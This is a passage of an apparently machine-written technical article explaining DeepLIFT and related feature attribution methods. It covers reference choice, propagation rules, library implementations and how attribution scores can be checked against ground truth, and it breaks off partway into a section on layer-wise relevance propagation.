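# DeepLIFT and other feature attribution methods, and whether their scores can be checked automatically against a ground truth

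## What a feature attribution is and what it could be checked against

A feature attribution method gives each part of an input a numerical score for how much it contributed to one prediction by a trained machine-learning model. The parts are usually pixels for an image classifier, words or pieces of words for a language model, and the letters of a DNA sequence for a model of the genome. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, a widely used method for neural networks. DeepLIFT compares the state of every unit in the network on the actual input with that unit's state on a neutral input, and passes the differences back through the network to the input.

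Researchers have proposed dozens of other methods, which often give different scores for the same prediction. To choose among them, people need a way to test which scores are correct, preferably one that a computer can run without human judgment. Designing such a test requires first deciding what the scores are supposed to measure.

### The parts of a network

An input feature is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel or the income on a loan application. A neural network takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and passes it through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. A very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, z)$,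 which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, extra layers would add nothing, because a chain of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, called the logit, and a further step converts the logits into probabilities. Many attribution studies explain the logit of a single class, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) follows this convention. The logit is easier to divide up than the probability, because a probability close to 1 barely changes when the evidence changes, and it depends on the scores of all the other classes. Below, $F(x)$ stands for whichever output is under study.

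The gradient of $F$ is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all the slopes at once, working from the output back to the input layer by layer.

Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labels on a set of examples. Attribution is done after training, with the weights fixed, on one input at a time. It is meant to explain why the network gave a particular photograph a high score for "ship", which is a narrower question than how the network recognises ships in general. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives this example. In one photograph the prediction depended mostly on the wheelhouse, and in others on the sails or the bow. Averaged over all the ship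 pictures, the scores highlighted little more than the middle of the frame.

### A case where the answer is not in dispute

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of a prediction $F(x)$, relative to a reference input $x'$, as a vector

$$A_F(x, x') = (a_1, \dots, a_n),$$

where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to $F(x)$. The reference (many papers call it the baseline) is there because giving credit to something involves a comparison with its absence. A pixel always has some value, so somebody has to decide which value counts as "absent". For photographs people often choose black.

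The linear model $F(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 1$ outputs 7 for the input $(2, 1, 4)$ and 1 for a reference of all zeros. Multiplying each weight by its input gives the attribution $(6, -2, 2)$. These scores add up to 6, the difference between the two outputs, a property known as completeness. The gradient is the vector of weights, $(3, -2, 0.5)$, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same attribution. Setting features to zero and measuring the change in output also gives the same scores. For example, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 6, regardless of the other features' values or the order in which features are removed.

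Even here, the agreement holds only once the reference is fixed. With a reference of $(1, 1, 1)$, the attribution becomes $(3, 0, 1.5)$, and $x_2$ scores zero because it equals its reference value. Both attributions are correct, since each compares the input with a different reference.

### How nonlinearity breaks the agreement

A single ReLU is enough to make the calculations that coincided above give different results. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network whose output is $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - i_1 - i_2)$. The output is 0 when both inputs are 0, rises with their sum until it reaches 1, and then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient for each is zero because the output is flat there, and removing either input changes nothing because the other keeps the output at 1. Gradients and single removals therefore both give each input a score of zero, although the two inputs together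 produce the whole output. This problem is called saturation, and it was one of the main motives for DeepLIFT.

A better formula may not resolve problems like saturation, because reasonable attribution methods can disagree even when their arithmetic is correct. For example, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 between a reference of zeros and the input $(1, 3)$. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing that increase between the inputs. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up slopes as both inputs grow together from the reference. It gives the whole increase to $x_1$, the smaller input, which sets the output all the way along. A rule from game theory switches the inputs on one at a time, averages over the possible orders, and gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Deleting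 one feature at a time gives a third answer, a full 1 for each, because the output drops to zero either way.

Real networks contain very many such bends. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes some assumption about the reference, the route from reference to input, or the way credit passes through a layer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, find no consensus on what "attribution" means, but hold that some answers are bad under any definition, such as one that highlights features the model ignores completely. Attributions can therefore be tested for such errors, even if the tests cannot determine every score exactly.

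### Why people make poor judges

The obvious way to test attributions is to show them to people. This is easy for images, because the scores can be drawn as a heatmap over the picture, usually called a saliency map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports a study of such maps with 65 graduate students who had experience in computer vision. All the maps were made with the plain gradient method, but they came from three networks trained in different ways. The students rated on a five-point scale whether a map gave enough information to understand the network's decision. Maps from the ordinarily trained network averaged 2.08, while maps from a network trained to resist small disturbances of the input, with extra smoothing inside it, averaged 3.33. When the maps were shown side by side, 58% of the students picked the smoothed network's map as the most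 comprehensible and 15% picked the ordinary network's. Some praised a map because it "better matches the object" and faulted the noisy ones for marking irrelevant pixels.

However, the students could not know which pixels were irrelevant to the network. If a network relies on scattered pixels, an accurate map will look like noise. Zhou and colleagues raise the same doubt about SmoothGrad, a method promoted partly for its cleaner pictures, because it is unclear whether a correct map should be smooth.

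Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, offer more direct evidence. Their 136 participants worked with an AI system that answered questions about a text and highlighted passages to explain its answers. Some highlights came from two attribution methods, and others came from people who had marked up the text. The two kinds overlapped little. Participants found the human highlights more helpful, although these were not based on the model's calculations. Participants who trusted the system less and were less satisfied with its explanations tended to do better at the task. That correlation needs careful interpretation, because the experimenters had set the system to be wrong half the time, which made distrust useful. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people judge highlights by comparing them with their own sense of what is relevant, and they warn of "explanation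 confirmation bias".

This bias does the most damage where attribution would be most useful, which is when a model relies on something nobody expected. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner, and models that rely on similar cues keep turning up. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes networks that "detected" cancer from the staining habits of particular laboratories instead of from signs in the tissue. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) imagine X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. Most viewers would think a map that correctly highlighted the cross was a bad one. Human judges are also impractical, because comparing many methods across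 many models and datasets would require a great many of them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that such studies mix up. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which for an attribution mostly means how well it matches the features they expect to matter. An attribution can have either quality without the other. They consider plausible but unfaithful attributions potentially the worst kind, and give the example of a judge who mistakes an explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's real grounds.

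Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement in faithfulness tests, because people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help users do their work does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions that came with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not show what the model had used.

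Papers do not always use the terms with these meanings. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) studies saliency maps for blurred photographs. In one example, the network's label was "Fish", but the map highlighted a man in the picture. Zhang et al. accept that the map represents what the network found important in the blurred image, but they count it as unfaithful because it differs from the map for the sharp photograph. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, training a network to restore the sharp photograph's map is closer to improving plausibility than faithfulness.

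*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness with proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary from task to task.

### Two ground truths

The term "ground truth" is similarly ambiguous. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Both recognised horses very accurately, but about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small watermark in a corner giving their source, which nobody had noticed. One classifier, an older design based on Fisher vectors, relied mainly on this tag. Cutting the tag out sharply lowered its "horse" score, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The other classifier was a deep neural network.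 Its attributions fell on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely changed its decision.

The data ground truth is the set of features that determine the label in the process that produced the data. For both classifiers this is the horse, because people labelled the pictures according to the animal. The model ground truth is the set of features that change the trained model's output, whether or not they should. For the deep network this was the horse and its rider, but for the Fisher vector classifier it was largely the tag. An attribution that highlighted the tag would therefore match the model ground truth for the Fisher vector classifier but not the data ground truth. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, draw the same distinction and prefer the model ground truth, though the choice remains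 contested.

A model can also rely on more than one cue. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, trained networks to tell horses from zebras after stamping watermarks on varying shares of the zebra pictures. At the extreme, a network learned only the watermark. It scored 100% when every test zebra had a watermark and 50% when none did, because it then called every animal a horse. With watermarks on about 15% of the zebras, accuracy on clean pictures hardly fell, but the attributions already gave the watermark a strong influence alongside real features such as the eyes. A ground truth that listed only the animal or only the watermark would be incomplete for that network.

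This is why human annotation is a weak standard, even when a computer does the scoring. A common procedure measures how much of the attribution falls inside an outline or box that people have drawn around the object, so the score depends on where people expect the evidence to be. DFKI, a German AI research centre, therefore lists comparisons with human-annotated data under plausibility in its catalogue of evaluation methods. An object's surroundings can also be legitimate evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a cabbage butterfly where the attributions include pixels of the leaf it sits on, and scoring against a box around the butterfly would count those pixels as errors.

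An object mask can serve as a model ground truth if experimenters first establish that the model uses the object. Domeniconi and colleagues placed six kinds of geometric shape on busy drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same mix of backgrounds for every class, so the background had no bearing on the label. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy, so it was reasonable to assume that the shapes drove the predictions. However, the mask does not show how much each pixel within the shape contributed, because a network might tell a triangle from a circle by a single corner.

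### The kinds of automatic test

Researchers have tried to replace the human judge in five main ways:

- deleting the highest-ranked features and recording how fast the model's output falls;
- planting a known signal in the training data, so that an accurate model has to use it;
- building a controlled model or dataset in which experimenters can remove each part and measure its effect;
- comparing attributions with biological knowledge, such as the DNA patterns to which proteins bind;
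- checking consistency, for example whether the attributions change when someone scrambles the model's weights.

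## How DeepLIFT computes its scores

These tests all start from a finished attribution, and their results are hard to interpret without knowing how the method produced it. DeepLIFT's calculation needs only arithmetic, so small examples can show where the scores come from and which ones depend on a choice the user makes.

### Two runs through the network

Shrikumar and colleagues run the trained network twice, once on the reference and once on the input they want to explain. Each neuron then has two activations. If a neuron's activation is $t$ on the actual input and $t^0$ on the reference, its difference-from-reference is

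$$\Delta t = t - t^0.$$

The user chooses only the reference input. The reference activations of the hidden neurons are whatever the network computes when it receives that input.

DeepLIFT divides the output's difference among the differences in an earlier layer. Suppose the neurons $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are together enough to compute $t$. Each of them gets a contribution, written $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$, and the contributions must satisfy

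$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

This property is completeness, which Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta. It doesn't determine how the output difference is divided among the inputs. A difference of 1 could be divided between two inputs as (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or even (7, −6), since each pair sums to 1. DeepLIFT's rules for each kind of layer determine which division it uses.

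### Multipliers and the chain rule

The rules work with ratios instead of the contributions themselves. The multiplier from $x$ to $t$ is the contribution divided by the input difference that caused it:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}.$$

The multiplier resembles a gradient, but covers the whole step from the reference to the actual input instead of a tiny change. Like gradients, multipliers obey a chain rule. If $x_i$ affects the output $z$ through hidden neurons $y_j$, then

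$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta z} = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z}\, m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}.$$

If completeness holds for each single layer, this definition makes it hold for the whole network. To see why, multiply both sides by $\Delta x_i$, add up over all the inputs and swap the order of the sums:

$$\sum_i \Delta x_i\, m_{\Delta x_i \Delta z} = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z} \sum_i \Delta x_i\, m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j} = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z}\, \Delta y_j = \Delta z.$$

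The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the reference through the network and store every activation.
2. Run the actual input through the network and subtract the stored activations.
3. Compute the multipliers between each layer and the next, using the rule for that kind of layer.
4. Starting from the output, combine the multipliers backwards with the chain rule, and multiply each input's final multiplier by its own difference.

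The last step is a single backward pass, which is also how software computes gradients. DeepLIFT therefore takes much less computation than changing the features one at a time. In silico mutagenesis, for example, changes each DNA letter in turn and records the change in the prediction. According to *Tutorial A3* in the documentation for tangermeme, a software package for genomic models, this takes three new predictions per letter, or 6,000 for the tutorial's 2,000-letter sequences. DeepLIFT takes one backward pass for each reference and each output of interest.

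### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers weighted sums, which include ordinary fully connected layers and convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image or sequence). If $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the bias $b$ is the same in both runs and cancels, leaving

$$\Delta y = \sum_i w_i\, \Delta x_i.$$

Each input's contribution is $w_i \Delta x_i$, so its multiplier is just the weight $w_i$.

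The Rescale rule covers functions of one input, such as the ReLU. If $y = f(x)$, there is only one input to receive credit, so completeness forces the whole of $\Delta y$ onto it and the multiplier is

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}.$$

On a graph of $f$, this ratio is the slope of the straight line joining the reference point to the actual point. When $\Delta x$ is close to zero, the division becomes numerically unstable. The gradient can then replace the ratio, because the ratio approaches the gradient as the two points meet.

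These two rules are enough for the saturated network from the previous section, $y = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - i_1 - i_2)$. With $g$ standing for the sum inside the ReLU and $h$ for the ReLU's output, the two runs give these values:

| Quantity | Reference (0, 0) | Input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 1 - i_1 - i_2$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h = \max(0, g)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $y = 1 - h$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

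The multiplier from $g$ to $h$ is $-1 / -2 = 0.5$, although the gradient there is zero. The weights from each input to $g$ and from $h$ to $y$ are all −1, so the chain rule gives each input a multiplier of $(-1)(0.5)(-1) = 0.5$. Each input changed by 1, so each scores 0.5, and the scores add up to the output difference of 1.

For the input (1, 3), $g$ falls by 4 while $h$ still falls by 1, so the multiplier drops to 0.25 and the scores become 0.25 and 0.75. Rescale therefore divides the credit in proportion to how much each input changed the sum, even though either input alone would have saturated the output.

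Gradients also fail at thresholds. A single ReLU with a bias of −10 computes $y = \max(0,\, x - 10)$. At $x = 9.99$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero. At $x = 10.01$ the gradient is 1, and gradient times input assigns 10.01 to $x$ and −10 to the bias. The score for $x$ has changed by about 10, although the input changed by only 0.02 and the output by 0.01. With a reference input of zero, DeepLIFT's multiplier at $x = 10.01$ is $0.01 / 10.01$. Multiplying this by the input difference of 10.01 gives a contribution of 0.01, which equals the output's difference from its reference. DeepLIFT's score grows continuously from zero as $x$ passes the threshold, and the method assigns nothing to the bias.

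### The RevealCancel rule

Rescale can still give a questionable answer when inputs work against each other inside the network. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with the minimum function from the previous section, which a network can compute as

$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \max(0,\, i_1 - i_2).$$

For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the sum inside the ReLU is $3 - 1 = 2$. The ReLU passes this on unchanged, so Rescale gives a multiplier of 1, and $i_1$ contributes 3 to the ReLU's output while $i_2$ contributes −1. The final step subtracts that output from $i_1$, which leaves $i_1$ with $3 - 3 = 0$ and $i_2$ with 1. Rescale therefore gives all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues call this misleading because it ignores that $i_2$ affects the ReLU's output only by cancelling part of $i_1$, and would have no effect on it if $i_1$ were zero.

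The RevealCancel rule separates the positive and negative parts of each difference:

$$\Delta x = \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-.$$

For a neuron that adds up weighted inputs, $\Delta x^+$ collects the terms that raise the sum and $\Delta x^-$ those that lower it. The rule then measures what each part does to $f$ when it arrives before the other part and when it arrives after, and takes the average:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big],$$

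$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^+)\big].$$

The positive and negative parts have separate multipliers, $\Delta y^+ / \Delta x^+$ and $\Delta y^- / \Delta x^-$.

In the example, $x^0 = 0$, $\Delta x^+ = 3$ and $\Delta x^- = -1$. Adding the positive part first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3. Adding it second raises the output only from 0 to 2, because the negative part has already moved the sum to −1. The average is 2.5. Adding the negative part first has no effect, since the ReLU's output is already zero. Adding it second lowers the output from 3 to 2, so its average is −0.5. After the final subtraction, $i_1$ scores $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ and $i_2$ scores $-(-0.5) = 0.5$.

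RevealCancel applies the game-theory rule from the previous section to two groups of inputs, positive and negative, rather than to each input separately. Inputs in the same group share one multiplier. If every input moves the sum in the same direction, one group is empty and RevealCancel gives the same result as Rescale. This happens in the saturated network above, where both rules give each input 0.5.

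The separation also affects the Linear rule, which normally uses the sign of $w_i \Delta x_i$ to decide whether an input belongs to the next neuron's positive or negative part. A hidden neuron's total difference $\Delta x_i$ can be zero because its positive and negative parts cancel, but both parts may still matter in later layers. Since the product then has no sign, Shrikumar and colleagues assign half the weight to each of the next neuron's parts.

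### When Rescale is the better choice

RevealCancel gives credit for effects that would have occurred if the other group had been absent, and sometimes those effects are noise. Suppose a ReLU with a bias of −10 should respond only to strong evidence. Relative to a reference of zero, the positive terms add 12 and the negative terms subtract 8. The total of 4 is below the threshold of 10, so the output stays at zero, and Rescale gives every input a score of zero. Under RevealCancel, the positive terms receive 1, the average of the 2 they would add to the output alone and the 0 they add when the negative terms are present. The negative terms receive −1. These scores still add up to zero, but RevealCancel has given nonzero scores to inputs that never activated the detector.

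Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend Rescale where a value below the threshold probably means nothing. In their simulated DNA task, the scores were cleanest with Rescale in the convolutional layers, which roughly detect motifs, and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, which combines the detections. On handwritten digits, however, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale made the results worse. The Kundaje laboratory's *DeepLIFT* software uses the mixture of rules by default for genomics and RevealCancel throughout in its digit example. The right rule thus depends on what a particular network's layers have learned to do, and users will often have to guess.

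### The 2016 preprint and the operations left open

*Not Just A Black Box*, a 2016 preprint by Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, describes an earlier version of DeepLIFT that already used differences from a reference, multipliers and the chain rule. In one example, a network's hidden ReLU has an activation of 2 on the reference and switches off when both inputs are −1. The output falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the gradients for both inputs are zero, but DeepLIFT still attributes one third of the fall to one input and two thirds to the other.

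The preprint gave each neuron a single multiplier and did not separate positive and negative parts. It therefore had no RevealCancel rule and could not split the credit for the minimum of two inputs between them. However, it proposed rules for several operations that the 2017 paper does not cover.

For a product of two activations, each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's reference and actual values. For example, if a signal rises from 1 to 5 while a gate that multiplies it rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the product rises from 0.2 to 4, a difference of 3.8. The signal's multiplier is the gate's average, 0.5, so the signal contributes $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. The gate's multiplier is the signal's average, 3, so the gate contributes $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$, and the two contributions add up to 3.8. Multiplying ordinary gradients by the differences would give 3.2 and 3, a total of 6.2.

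Products like this matter for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and use gates to control what they keep in memory. Shrikumar and colleagues listed recurrent networks as an open question in 2017, and later software has treated the gates differently. According to kundajelab, the SHAP library (a widely used package for explaining models) gives credit to both the gate and the signal. In their language benchmarks, Poerner and colleagues (2018) treated the gate as a fixed weight and gave all the credit to the signal. In the example above, their method would give the signal 3.8 and the gate nothing.

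The other open question was how to handle maximum operations. Many image and DNA networks contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small region. In the preprint, the neuron that is largest on the input received the whole difference. This rule fails if two neurons have values (5, 2) on the reference and (1, 2) on the input. The maximum falls from 5 to 2, but the second neuron, which is now the largest, stays at 2, so its multiplier would be −3 divided by zero. Ordinary gradients also fail here, giving a total contribution of zero instead of −3.

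In such cases, SHAP assigns the whole change in the maximum to one neuron. If the maximum rises, it chooses the neuron that is largest on the actual input, and if the maximum falls, it chooses the one that was largest on the reference, so here the first neuron gets −3. This preserves completeness, although assigning the whole change to one neuron is still a convention. kundajelab reports that the problem has not been serious in practice. It cannot arise when all the competing neurons have the same reference activation, because the largest neuron's difference from its reference then equals the maximum's.

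### Choosing the reference

The reference can change a score's sign as well as its size. For the ReLU with a bias of −10, an input of 15 produces an output of 5. With a reference of 0, the reference output is 0, so the input contributes 5. With a reference of 20, the reference output is 10, so the input contributes −5. A negative score therefore means that a feature lowered the output relative to its reference value, while unimportant features score close to zero.

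To choose a reference input, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used an all-black image, since black is the background. But a feature that equals its reference value always scores zero, so with a black reference only the strokes of a digit can get a nonzero score, and the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 scores zero even if the network relies on it.

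Photographs have no obvious background value to use as a reference. kundajelab compares two references for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A blurred copy of the photograph made the outlines of objects stand out in the scores. A black image gave more confusing scores, possibly because they also reflected colour. A blurred copy has nearly the same colours as the original, so the comparison mostly concerns edges and fine detail. In general, kundajelab advises choosing a reference that keeps the properties the user does not care about and scrambles the ones the user does, and checking that the network's output on the reference is as expected.

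DNA has no neutral letter. Networks usually receive each position as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. Users have several options:

- **All zeros.** No letter is present at any position.
- **Average letter frequencies.** Every position holds the same four numbers. In the simulation by Shrikumar and colleagues these were 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the frequencies of the background sequence.
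- **Shuffled copies.** The letters of the actual sequence appear in random order, which breaks up any motifs. The scores are usually averages over many shuffles.

The first two are off-distribution inputs, since no real sequence has an absent letter or one that is 30% A. The all-zeros reference also has a subtler problem, which Shrikumar and colleagues addressed in 2016. Suppose a first-layer neuron has weights of 5, 3, 3 and 1 for A, C, G and T at some position. Subtracting 3 from all four weights and adding 3 to the bias doesn't change the neuron's activation on any real sequence, because exactly one letter is always present. But an A at that position now contributes 2 to the neuron instead of 5, so two networks that agree on every possible DNA sequence can get different scores. The 2016 solution was to shift the weights at each position so that they average zero. An all-zeros input then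 gives the neuron the average of its activations for the four letters. Using the letter frequencies as the reference also removes the problem, because the four numbers at each position add up to 1 in both the real sequence and the reference, so the constant cancels. In the example, the position with the A then contributes 2 with either set of weights.

Shuffled copies are at least possible DNA sequences. By default, tangermeme uses dinucleotide shuffles, which preserve the count of each pair of neighbouring letters. Cells attach methyl groups to some pairs, so a shuffle that changed how often those pairs occur would mix this chemical effect with the effect of the motifs. SHAP's *DeepExplainer Genomics Example* uses the same kind of reference and creates a separate set of shuffles for each input.

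A single shuffle gives erratic results, because some letters end up where they started and so score zero. The tangermeme tutorial demonstrates this with a random sequence that contains two copies of a motif called AP-1. With one shuffle, several letters in the second copy scored zero. With 2, 5, 20 and 50 shuffles, the scores of the two copies became more alike, and each increase made less difference than the last. A user can also take advantage of this effect by shuffling only one stretch of the sequence, so that everything outside it scores zero and the scores inside it reflect only what that stretch adds to the prediction.

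Averaging the scores over several references also changes their sum to the output minus the average output for those references. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) gives an example in which a network predicts daily bicycle rentals from the weather and the type of day, with other days in the dataset as references. For one cold day, the network predicted 2,994 rentals, and the scores added up to −1,416, the difference between that prediction and the average prediction for the reference days. Temperature was an important factor, at about 8 °C compared with an average of about 15 °C. The scores explain why the network predicted fewer rentals than on a typical day. With a reference of zero for every feature, they would have explained the difference from the prediction for a day that may never have existed.

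The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 reference examples, since the random error shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. Using more references makes the average more stable but doesn't show whether the user chose the right kind. kundajelab describes finding the best reference as an open problem, and Shrikumar and colleagues also left open how to compute a good one from data. tangermeme's tutorial says the uncertainty is partly because "there is not really a clear way to evaluate references". So when DeepLIFT scores poorly on a test, it can be hard to tell whether the method or the reference is at fault.

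### Which output to explain

DeepLIFT can divide up any neuron's difference, but Shrikumar and colleagues also choose the logit, because completeness would distort scores taken at the probability. Suppose a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, receives the sum of two inputs. With both inputs at their reference value of zero, the output is 0.5, so the scores can add up to at most 0.5. For the input (50, 0), the output is almost 1, and the scores are 0.5 and 0. For (100, 100), the output is still almost 1, but each input scores 0.25, so the first input's score has halved even though the input has doubled. At the logit, its score doubles from 50 to 100, which makes scores from different inputs easier to compare.

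With several classes, using the logits creates a different problem. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves those probabilities unchanged. A pixel that raises every class's logit by 5 therefore has no effect on the prediction, yet it would score 5 for every class. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average over all $n$ classes. If $C_k$ is the pixel's contribution to the logit of class $k$, its corrected contribution is

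$$C'_k = C_k - \frac{C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n}{n}.$$

The pixel in the example now scores zero for every class. If a pixel contributed 5, 5 and 2 to three classes, the corrected scores would be 1, 1 and −2, so it would mainly count against the third class. The 2016 preprint obtained the same result by subtracting the average from the weights of the last layer before running DeepLIFT.

### What the common software computes

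Most people run DeepLIFT through general-purpose libraries, which implement only part of the method. Captum, Meta's library for PyTorch models, supports Rescale in its *DeepLift* implementation and lists RevealCancel as planned for later releases. For the layers in the 2017 paper, SHAP's DeepExplainer is equivalent to Rescale averaged over several references. tangermeme's version is based on Captum's and also uses Rescale. These libraries replace the gradient of each nonlinear function with DeepLIFT's multiplier, and kundajelab explains that RevealCancel does not fit easily into that scheme.

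| Software | Rules for nonlinear functions | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| kundajelab | Rescale, RevealCancel or a mixture | Chosen by the user; shuffles in the DNA example |
| Captum | Rescale | All zeros unless the user supplies another |
| SHAP | Rescale | A set of examples from the user |
| tangermeme | Rescale | Dinucleotide shuffles by default |
| innsight, by Koenen and Wright | Rescale by default, RevealCancel as an option | All zeros by default |

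DeepLIFT's scores can therefore depend on the choice of software, and they can also depend on how a programmer writes the network. Captum has a special rule for the minimum of two varying inputs, which averages over the two orders of switching them on. If a programmer computes the minimum of 3 and 1 with PyTorch's built-in function, this rule gives each input a score of 0.5. If the programmer writes $i_1 - \max(0,\, i_1 - i_2)$ instead, Captum applies Rescale to the ReLU and gives $i_1$ a score of 0 and $i_2$ a score of 1. The two programs compute the same function, so no experiment that only changes inputs and records outputs could distinguish them.

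Users can check a calculation by comparing the sum of the scores with the output difference. Captum and tangermeme report the gap between the two as the "convergence delta". In the tangermeme tutorial, it was around one millionth or less on a CPU and up to about 0.0005 on a GPU, which rounds numbers more coarsely. A large gap can reveal a mistake. For example, tangermeme treats any operation it does not recognise as linear, so an unfamiliar nonlinear layer may break completeness and trigger a warning. But passing the check only shows that the scores add up to the output difference. For the minimum of 3 and 1, the scores (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) both pass with a gap of zero.

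## How DeepLIFT relates to gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values

DeepLIFT's relatives have their own ways of dividing the output difference among the features, and some of them give up completeness. A single ReLU with a threshold is enough to show most of the differences:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

This function outputs 2 at the input (2, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0), so a complete attribution must add up to 2.

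### Slopes and single removals

Gradient saliency uses the slope itself as the score, $a_i = \partial F / \partial x_i$, often without its sign. It needs one forward and one backward pass. At (2, 1) the ReLU is on and both slopes are 1, so the scores are (1, 1). SmoothGrad averages the slopes over many noisy copies of the input and needs a backward pass for each copy.

A slope doesn't measure how much a feature contributed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments that grow to a total of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. Someone who puts \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second ends up with \$115,000. The second investment has the larger slope, so it is the better place to put the next dollar, but the first supplied \$105,000 of the total.

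Gradient times input, $a_i = x_i\, \partial F / \partial x_i$, gives those two amounts for the investments and takes the same amount of computation as the gradient. For the ReLU it gives (2, 1), which adds up to 3 instead of 2, because it uses the slope at the input all the way down to zero. A straight line with that slope would reach −1 at the reference, whereas the ReLU stops at 0.

Occlusion sets one feature at a time to its reference value and records the fall in the output:

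$$a_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_i = x_i').$$

Occlusion needs one extra forward pass per feature. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output from 2 to 0 and removing $x_2$ lowers it from 2 to 1, so the scores are again (2, 1). They match gradient times input here only by coincidence. At (0.8, 0.8), gradient times input gives 0.8 to each feature and occlusion gives 0.6. For images, people usually cover a patch of pixels at once, and the patch size affects the scores. In an example by Ancona and colleagues, the scores concentrated on the main subject of a photograph only when the patches were large.

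### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is older than DeepLIFT and also works backwards through the layers. It starts with the output's value, which it calls relevance, and each neuron shares its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their weighted activations. Under the basic rule, neuron $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{b_j + \sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

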